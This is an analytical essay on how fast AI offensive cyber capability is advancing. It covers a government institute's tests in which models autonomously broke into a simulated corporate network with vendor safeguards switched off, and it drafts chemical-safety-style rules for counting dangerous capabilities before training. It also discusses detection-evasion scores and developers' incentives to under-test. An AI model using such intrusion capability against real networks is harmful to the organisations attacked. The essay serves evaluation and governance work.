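The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, tracks hacking ability across successive models. Its method, described in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, uses a set of tasks with estimates of how long a human expert would need for each. AISI finds each model's time horizon, which is the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time, and fits an exponential curve to the time horizons of the best models over time.

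In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had cut the figure to 4.7 months. Two new models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then did much better than either trend implied.

Other groups got broadly similar rates. Results on software tasks from METR, a research non-profit, imply a doubling every 4.2 months since late 2024. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, working with ten security professionals, estimated a doubling every 5.7 months for hacking tasks since 2024, or every 9.8 months if the trend starts in 2019.

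Small differences in the doubling time matter a great deal over a few years. AISI gives Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, a horizon of 16 minutes. Reaching eight hours would take 4.9 doublings, or 39 months if the horizon doubles every 8 months and 23 months if it doubles every 4.7. Yet by May 2026, only eight months later, Mythos Preview was completing all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more, on every attempt. Sonnet 4.5 may have been below the trend line, but even starting from one hour, reaching eight hours would have taken 14 months at the faster rate.

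Six tasks provide limited evidence about such long horizons, and AISI had few human timings for them. It warned that its curve was not a prediction and could not show when AI would reach any particular threshold.

### The Zero Energy test

In April 2026 Mythos Preview had also become the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI had planted a weak route in it for models to find. AISI then spent five months building a harder simulation, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. It represents the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. The network follows many standard defensive practices, and nobody planted a way in. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

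AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into Zero Energy without human help in every run they completed, which GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model tested, never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the median times and costs.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
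|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen a model do in its simulations before.

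Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes a test that was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies to hacking requests in public use. The network had automated defences but no security staff watching it. A mistake in the set-up also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, so although they had no passwords, they started roughly where an intruder already inside the network would. The test therefore doesn't show that they could get in from outside or avoid detection by an alert security team. The network was also smaller than most companies' networks, which gave the models less to navigate but fewer ways in. The models had no internet access, and AISI thinks they can probably do more than the test revealed.

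### How abrupt the jump was

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation from September, compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on individual skills. Success rates rose from 94% to 100% in simulated network attacks and from 85% to 100% in finding and exploiting software flaws, but hardly changed in evading detection, at 51% and 52%.

The p¹⁰ argument explains part of the contrast with Zero Energy. A model with an 85% chance of success at each of ten steps would complete all ten in about 20% of attempts, while one that never failed a step would always complete them. But a model with a 20% chance would be expected to succeed occasionally, and Sol never did.

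A better explanation may be that Irregular's figures are averages over many challenges. A model that scores 85% might solve most kinds of challenge every time and a few kinds never. If one of those few lies on the only route through a network, the model fails on every attempt until it learns to solve that kind. A forecaster would then need to know which skills the task requires and how good the model is at the weakest of them. Zero Energy had no planted route, so even its designers did not know which skills an attacker would need.

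The jump may also have been smaller than it looks. AISI says Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions. Sol is OpenAI's cheaper line, so some of the gap could reflect the difference between two products. Eleven successes in eleven runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 76%. Even so, going from no successes to at least three in four is a very large change between a model released in July and one that Irregular was testing in September.

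### Whether anyone had forecast it

AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote of the result, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." According to Thesis9, AISI has repeatedly had to revise its forecasts upwards this year. NCSC, which had reviewed the design, titled its response *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

OpenAI had more warning. In August, before releasing GPT-6 Astra, it said early test results were strong enough that it could not rule out the "Critical" level for hacking, the highest in its framework. It had rated Sol and earlier models one level lower, at "High". One way for a model to reach "Critical" is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal, which is close to what Zero Energy measures.

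The developer recognised months before AISI's result that such an ability was possible, but only by testing a model that already existed. Nobody appears to have published a forecast, before GPT-6 Astra was trained, that the next model would be able to do this. Even after training, the model's level of ability was hard to judge. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but had not succeeded against fully hardened targets. The two evaluators' results don't contradict each other, because they used different targets and "hardened" has no fixed meaning. Still, someone who had read only the September evaluation would have had little reason to expect eleven successes out of eleven.

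### Abilities that appear after training

A model can become more capable after training ends because people learn to use it better. In 2022 researchers found that a version of GPT-3, a model first described in 2020, reasoned better when asked to work through a problem step by step. Nobody testing GPT-3 in 2020 could have allowed for this, because the technique was not yet known.

Small models can give misleading advice about such techniques. Wei and colleagues report that asking for intermediate steps beat ordinary prompting only in models trained with about 10²³ operations or more. Fine-tuning a model to follow instructions made one family of models worse at 7 × 10²¹ operations and better at 10²³. A developer who tried it only on the smaller models would have expected it to do harm at any size. (Other researchers soon got the technique to work in smaller models of a different design, so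 the scale at which a technique starts to help isn't fixed either.)

Models also perform better with more computation at the time of use. AISI limits them to 2.5 million tokens per task in its trend measurements to keep results comparable over the years, and it acknowledges that this understates what they can do. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time within the limit, and all six every time without it. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens in the network simulations, and performance was probably still rising at that point.

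An attacker can also simply try again. If a single attempt succeeds with probability P, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − P)ᵏ

If each of ten steps succeeds 80% of the time, a single attempt has an 11% chance of completing all ten, but ten independent attempts have a 68% chance of at least one success. Many attackers could afford ten attempts at a few hundred dollars each, though each failure might alert the defenders.

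A model's performance also depends on the information a user supplies. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) forecasts performance from both training compute and the length of the text supplied with the task. Its formula worked well on versions of Llama 2, a model from 2023, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. To forecast performance on a dangerous task this way, a developer would have to guess what material users will have.

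Developers also keep improving models after the first tests. AISI received a later snapshot of Mythos Preview, still under the same name. It completed Cooling Tower, a simulation no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

Better prompts, longer runs and repeated attempts add nothing to training compute, so the compute thresholds in current laws do not count them. A finding that a model can do something dangerous remains true as long as the model is available, but because of these methods, a finding that it can't may hold only until somebody thinks of a better way to use it.

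### Kind, level and timing

The kinds of dangerous ability are mostly foreseeable. People already know how to break into networks and make weapons, and earlier models usually show a weaker form of the same skill. OpenAI defined Critical hacking ability well before it had a model that met the definition. Foresight is limited because language models learn many tasks that nobody deliberately trains them to do, and Wei and colleagues think researchers probably don't know the full range. But a developer in 2026 could hardly claim that a model's hacking skill was unforeseeable.

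The level of an ability is harder to foresee, and how precisely it can be forecast depends on the kind of task. A developer with a series of similar smaller models, or with snapshots from a training run in progress, can often predict the score on a benchmark with many questions to within a few percentage points. For a long attack that fails if one skill is missing, the forecast before training should be a wide range. A developer can still say that it cannot rule out a given level, as OpenAI did in August, which takes much less evidence than predicting that the model will reach that level.

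Forecasts have been least accurate about timing. Between November 2025 and December 2026, AISI's errors about hacking were all underestimates of how fast AI would improve. AISI nearly halved its estimate of the doubling time, two models then exceeded the trend implied by the new estimate, and a simulation that had taken five months to build was beaten the first time AISI used it. Forecasters could reasonably assume earlier dates than the trend gives, although one year of errors in one field is weak evidence of how much earlier.

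## Drafting a loss-of-control rule for AI training and testing it

A rule that made developers count capabilities before training would have to rely on forecasts that give only a range or a probability. Nobody appears to have proposed Seveso's loss-of-control rule as a precedent for such a rule. Researchers who write about AI sometimes cite chemical safety law, but they borrow other parts of it.

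### What AI researchers have borrowed

Most comparisons are with industries other than chemicals. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that writers on safety regulation draw mainly on nuclear power, aviation, pharmaceuticals and finance. One idea they take from nuclear law is "affirmative safety", under which a developer must show that its activities keep certain risks below set limits.

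In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) want the law to make each AI firm write and follow its own plan for finding and controlling risks, as some laws on accident prevention and chemical facility security already require. They think AI systems, like chemical plants, differ too much for one set of detailed rules. As evidence that such laws work, they cite a fall in toxic air pollution in American states that required firms to plan how to prevent it. They leave open which AI systems should need a plan, but suggest that policymakers begin by asking what is the worst that could happen. For chemical sites, the tonnages listed in Annex I serve this purpose.

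Other researchers have borrowed the safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) mentions British rules for onshore and offshore petrochemical plants among its precedents. Seveso's safety report is a document of this kind, but an operator writes one only after working out that its site is upper tier. The loss-of-control rule applies earlier, when the operator is working out the site's tier.

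Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, doubt that AI safety cases keep much of the original method. In older industries, engineers start the safety case during design and update it until the system is scrapped. AI researchers mostly describe an argument, made just before release, that the finished model has not shown dangerous abilities. Feakins and colleagues object that aircraft are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, not merely because they don't crash in tests. This criticism is a reason to look at the inventory rule, which applies before a site starts up.

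Koessler and colleagues reviewed risk limits in several industries, including the transport and storage of hazardous materials. Those limits set an acceptable probability of harm, whereas Annex I sets tonnages.

None of these works uses the rule on substances generated in an accident. The comparison and draft clauses below are therefore new analysis that no regulator or researcher has endorsed.

### The rule part by part

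| Part of the Seveso rule | Nearest equivalent in AI | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Closed list of substances and hazard categories | List of dangerous capabilities, such as the four risks in the EU code of practice | Good for dangers people already know |
| Qualifying quantity in tonnes | Level of ability in a test | Poor, because there is no agreed unit |
| Process or store in an installation | Training run, with later fine-tuning | Good |
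| Loss of control | Nothing, if training goes to plan | Bad |
| "Reasonable to foresee" | Forecast from smaller or earlier models | Fair, if the rule says how likely is likely enough |
| Credit for safeguards | Measures that stop an ability from forming | Partial, because most AI safeguards only limit its use |

No unit measures AI capabilities the way tonnes measure chlorine, where a tonne is the same amount in any tank and two tonnes are twice as much. Testers report success rates, the length of the tasks a model can finish, or expert opinions, and there is no agreed way to convert one into another. Training also has no equivalent of a mass balance, which uses the number of atoms in a chemical batch to set an upper limit on how much dioxin it could form.

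*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) criticises thresholds more generally, because most risks vary continuously while a threshold divides them at a single point. Seveso's tonnage thresholds have the same defect and still work tolerably well. The lack of a unit comparable to the tonne is a more serious problem for AI, because two honest testers can disagree about whether a model has reached the threshold.

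"Loss of control" is the part of Seveso's wording that fits AI least well. At ICMESA, dioxin formed because a batch meant to produce TCP overheated. When a developer trains a model to be capable, a dangerous ability can appear even if every machine works as intended. The EU code also uses the phrase differently, to mean people losing control over a model, which a finished model might cause without any fault in the training run. Copying Seveso's wording into an AI law would therefore invite readers to apply it to the wrong event.

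Seveso's "anticipated presence" limb, which covers the output of a production line that has not started, fits ordinary training better than the loss-of-control limb does. But it covers only what an operator expects to make. A developer that sees a 15% chance of a dangerous capability does not expect it, and nothing has gone wrong in training, so neither limb covers the capability. An AI rule would have to apply the foreseeability standard to processes that go to plan. HSE sometimes uses "anticipated presence" in a looser sense that describes this case fairly well.

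### Replies from within Seveso

A closed list misses any dangerous ability that is not on it. Seveso partly addresses this problem in Note 5, which puts unclassified materials in the most similar category. Likewise, if a developer found that its model could take over a power station's controls, it could place that ability under cyberattacks until legislators updated the list. This remedy depends on somebody noticing the ability, so before training it cannot cover one that nobody has imagined.

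The missing mass balance might matter less if regulators set cautious defaults, as KAS-43 does for warehouse goods of unknown composition. A regulator could publish a rate of improvement that developers must assume unless they have better evidence. For hacking, it might use the AI Security Institute's estimate that time horizons double every 4.7 months:

later horizon = earlier horizon × 2^(months/4.7)

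Starting from Claude Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes, this gives 52 minutes eight months later, when Claude Mythos Preview was already finishing tasks of eight hours or more. Even starting from one hour gives only about three and a quarter hours. To catch that model, the default would have needed a safety margin between 2.5 and 9, depending on the starting point. KAS-43's defaults can also be several times too high for a particular warehouse, so a margin of 2.5 would not be out of line with chemical practice. A margin of 9 would also catch many models that turned out to be harmless.

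A third reply is that Seveso already allows differences of judgement about what is foreseeable, so imprecision alone does not disqualify a rule. This reply is weaker for AI because a model can do harm wherever somebody can run it, whereas a chemical operator's bad judgement mostly endangers people who live near its site.

### Three draft clauses

Suppose that each clause imposes the same duties when a capability counts under it. Before training starts, the developer must notify a regulator, protect the model against theft, and plan to keep it isolated from customers and outside networks until tests are complete.

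| Clause | Wording |
|---|---|
| A: literal transfer | A listed capability counts if it is reasonable to foresee that loss of control of the training process may generate it at or above its threshold. |
| B: forecast | A listed capability counts if a forecast shows that the model may reach its threshold. |
| C: presumption | If training will exceed the set scale, every listed capability counts until testing rules it out. |

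Clause A would cover faults, such as a programming error that rewards a model for the wrong behaviour, or a run that continues past its planned end. It would miss abilities that arise in ordinary training, which are the main concern. The British dispute over batteries involves a similar problem, in that a definition can exclude a hazard both sides agree is foreseeable.

Trials that measure how much a model helps people do harm can take months, and new versions come out much faster than that. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) therefore suggests predicting the result for a minor new version from its benchmark scores, and running a full trial only if the prediction passes a preset threshold. Clause B would use a similar trigger, but it would require the forecast before the model has any scores.

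Forecasting methods are improving, mostly for simple abilities. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) predicted when individual language models would develop induction heads, small mechanisms that let a model continue a repeated pattern. The forecasts relied on an earlier signal inside each model, so they could be made only after training had begun. The method raised no false alarms in 18 further runs where the researchers had blocked the ability from forming. With so few runs, the false-alarm rate could still be about 15%. Continuing a pattern is also a much simpler ability than breaking into a network.

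*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how researchers fine-tune a weaker model on a task to bring out an ability that would otherwise appear only in more capable models. Chemists heat a small sample in a calorimeter for much the same reason. A developer could try fine-tuning its current model this way before starting to train a larger one.

Clause C is the closest to existing proposals. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, crossing a compute threshold creates a presumption that a model is more likely to have dangerous capabilities, especially unknown ones. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues for testing every model above a threshold and restricting only those whose results justify it. Clause C is stricter because its precautions apply while tests are pending. *Training Compute Thresholds* accepts compute-based precautions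 as long as developers may drop them if they prove unnecessary.

The presumption also gives some protection against abilities that are not on the list. Isolation and security against theft work whatever a model can do, so they would also contain an unlisted ability for as long as any listed one still counted.

Its weakness is that one scale cannot suit every kind of model. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives the example of MegaSyn, a program for designing drugs. When researchers set it to look for toxic molecules instead, it found tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours. A specialised model like that can need far less compute than a chatbot. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, a United States executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10²³ operations, a thousandth of its general figure. Clause C would similarly need different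 scales for different kinds of model.

### A training run with a 15% chance

Suppose clause C applies to training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and a developer plans a run of 3 × 10²⁶. Cyberattack is on the list, and its threshold is the ability to break into a defended company network without human help. The developer's forecasters give the model a 15% chance of reaching that threshold and expect training to go to plan.

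The result depends on the clause and on how a regulator reads words such as "may" and "rules it out". The table compares three tests: the British "could or might happen" test, the German test, which gives credit for two independent safeguards or one inherently safe measure, and a possible third test of whether the event is more likely than not.

| | British test | German test | More likely than not |
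|---|---|---|---|
| Clause A | Does not count | Does not count | Does not count |
| Clause B | Counts | Counts, unless safeguards prevent it | Does not count |
| Clause C | Counts until tests leave no realistic doubt | Counts until tests or safeguards exclude it | Counts until the first clean test |

Clause A gives the same answer throughout because no loss of control is in prospect. Under clause B, the British test is easy to apply because most people would agree that something with a 15% chance, or about one in seven, might happen.

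The German test also counts the capability, and the developer would struggle to avoid this through safeguards. Filters that refuse hacking requests would earn no credit, because they limit what users can do with an ability that has already formed. Telling staff to watch the run would earn no credit either. The developer might remove hacking material from the training data and add an automatic system that halts training when a snapshot scores too high on hacking tests. These two measures are probably not independent, since both rely on somebody having identified the right skills in advance. Training a much smaller model would come closest to an inherently safe measure.

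The more-likely-than-not test suits clause B badly. It treats a missed danger and a false alarm as equally costly. If a false alarm costs F and a miss costs M, counting a capability with probability p is worthwhile when:

p > F/(F + M)

At 15%, counting is worthwhile if a miss does more than 5.7 times as much harm as a false alarm. Notification, security and some weeks of isolation are expensive for a company, but a model that can break into defended networks could easily do damage worth more than six times that expense. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes the same asymmetry on a smaller scale, when forecasting whether a model will memorise a particular text. A miss there means training a full model that leaks the text, while a false alarm only wastes a trial run that takes little compute.

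The test also ignores the number of developers. If ten developers each had an independent 15% chance of producing a model that crosses the threshold, the chance of at least one such model would be 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%, yet none of them would have to count the capability. Real developers use similar methods, so their results would tend to be correlated and the true figure would be lower.

Clause C raises a different difficulty, which is deciding when tests have ruled a capability out. Suppose the finished model fails every hacking test, and the tests would have caught the ability 80% of the time if it were there. The remaining chance is:

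(0.15 × 0.2)/(0.15 × 0.2 + 0.85) = 3.4%

An average person might still say that something with a one-in-29 chance could happen. To bring the chance below 1%, the tests would have to catch the ability more than about 94% of the time. A usable version of clause C would therefore state a figure for the remaining chance that the ability is present but undetected, and require the developer to show how often its tests find abilities known to be present.

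### The clauses and the Zero Energy result

The clauses can be tested on a real model, GPT-6 Astra, which broke into the AI Security Institute's Zero Energy network in every completed run. No one has reported an accident in its training, so clause A would not have covered its ability to break into the network.

Under clause B the answer again depends on the test. The institute expected its simulation to remain unbeaten for much longer, and a forecast based on that would have put the chance well below half. By the British test the ability probably counts, because OpenAI had already given the previous model its second-highest rating for hacking, and an average person who knew that would believe the next model might go further. This is easier to judge in hindsight. Before training, the developer would have had to weigh that rating against the fact that no model had beaten the simulation.

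Clause C applies to any training run above a set scale, so it requires no forecast. However, most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, so a clause with California's threshold of 10²⁶ could miss a model of similar ability. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ would be safer.

If the presumption had applied, somebody would have had to decide when to lift it. In September the evaluator Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra had not succeeded against fully hardened targets. A regulator that accepted that this ruled out the ability would have ended the precautions before the institute published its result in December. But under clause C the precautions would have stayed in place, because OpenAI had said in August that it could not rule out the highest level.

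### Adding up capabilities

If a model reaches 0.7 of the threshold for cyberattacks and 0.5 of the threshold for harmful manipulation, Seveso's summation rule would give 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2, enough to bring the model into the tier. But that total depends on how the tester chooses to score each capability.

Suppose the cyber threshold is an 80% success rate in attacks on a test network, and the model succeeds in 56%, which is 0.7 of the threshold. The model's other ratios add 0.5, so the sum is 1.2. If each attack takes ten equally hard, independent steps, the model succeeds at about 94.4% of steps and the threshold is equivalent to 97.8%. The ratio is then 0.96 and the sum is 1.46. If the test instead required two successful attacks in a row, the model would score 31% against a threshold of 64%, giving a ratio of 0.49 and a sum of 0.99. The same model is inside the tier on the first two measures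 and outside it on the third, a problem Seveso avoids by measuring quantities in tonnes.

Adding the fractions makes sense only if they all measure the same thing, and the obvious candidate is expected harm. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes basing misuse thresholds on it. The method breaks each danger into scenarios, separates the harm AI adds from the harm that would happen anyway, and uses benchmark scores to estimate the added harm. Koessler and colleagues also favour common units, such as expected deaths or economic damage, so that limits for different dangers are equally strict.

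They also describe a case where regulators did combine dangers. American rules for rocket launches once set separate limits of 30 in a million for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. The regulator replaced them with one limit of 100 in a million for all three. The three risks can meaningfully be added because each measures the same kind of harm from the same launch.

Even with a common unit, harm may not rise in proportion to ability. Suppose each threshold is set at the level of ability expected to cause $1 billion of damage a year. A model at 0.7 of the cyber threshold might add only $200 million, because most of its attacks still fail, and being at 0.5 of the manipulation threshold might add another $50 million. The summation rule would give 1.2, although the combined harm would be only a quarter of the $1 billion that each threshold represents.

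Abilities can also interact in ways that simple addition doesn't capture. Suppose now that 0.7 is the model's chance of getting through a network and 0.5 is its chance of tricking an employee into giving up a password. If an attacker needs both, the attack succeeds 0.7 × 0.5 = 35% of the time. If either is enough, it succeeds 1 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 85% of the time.

Seveso keeps health, physical and environmental hazards in separate sums. An AI law would need similar groups, because hacking and manipulation often belong in the same attack, but hacking and help with biological weapons rarely do. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* uses a separate approach for models that automate AI research, so its common measure does not cover every danger. A duty to test combinations would be better than a sum. If a model passed half the threshold for each of two capabilities, the developer would have to test it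 on realistic attacks that use both.

### Who decides, and the incentive not to look

Clause B would leave the decision to the developer, as Seveso leaves it to the operator. The developer would make the forecast, choose the method and bear the cost if the answer is yes. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies have an incentive to produce low risk estimates when decisions depend on them. They suggest bringing in outside assessors and giving each group part of the question. One group might estimate the chance that a model helps someone acquire a pathogen and another the chance that it helps them release it, so that no group can control the overall estimate. They also think regulators have a better claim than companies to decide how much risk is acceptable, since the public bears it.

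Clause B as drafted also gives developers a reason not to forecast, because a developer that makes no forecast has no capabilities to count. Clause B could adopt the objective standard that fixed the same flaw in Seveso II, by counting any capability that a competent developer's forecast would show. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* suggests that a court could also treat heavy training compute as a sign that harm was foreseeable, in which case a developer would gain little by not forecasting.

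Clause C discourages developers from leaving capabilities untested, because an untested capability continues to count. The first decision is also easy to check, since the companies that rent out computing power can confirm how much a developer used. But a developer that wants the presumption lifted has reason to test briefly and with poor instructions, so an independent body should run the decisive tests or at least repeat them. Developers might also plan training runs just below 10²⁶ operations. *Training Compute Thresholds* reports that improvements made after the main training run can be worth 5 to 20 times as much compute, so a model trained just below that scale could end up performing like one well above it.

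*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), which discusses a government-led programme to build very advanced AI, offers a way to make the consequences of honest reporting less severe. Developers would report when any capability on a fixed list reached a level well below the one that would halt work, so an early report would lead to questions and closer attention rather than a shutdown.

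The assessment also has to be repeated. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case that allows for a year of improvements in prompting and similar techniques, and for further training with up to 10% of the original compute. Once a developer exceeds either limit, it must write a new case. The same limits would suit clauses B and C, with extra checks at fixed points during training and before staff use the model. Reassessment is of little use once a developer has published a model's parameters, because anyone may have kept a copy. Before such a release, the developer would have to allow for every improvement that others might later make.
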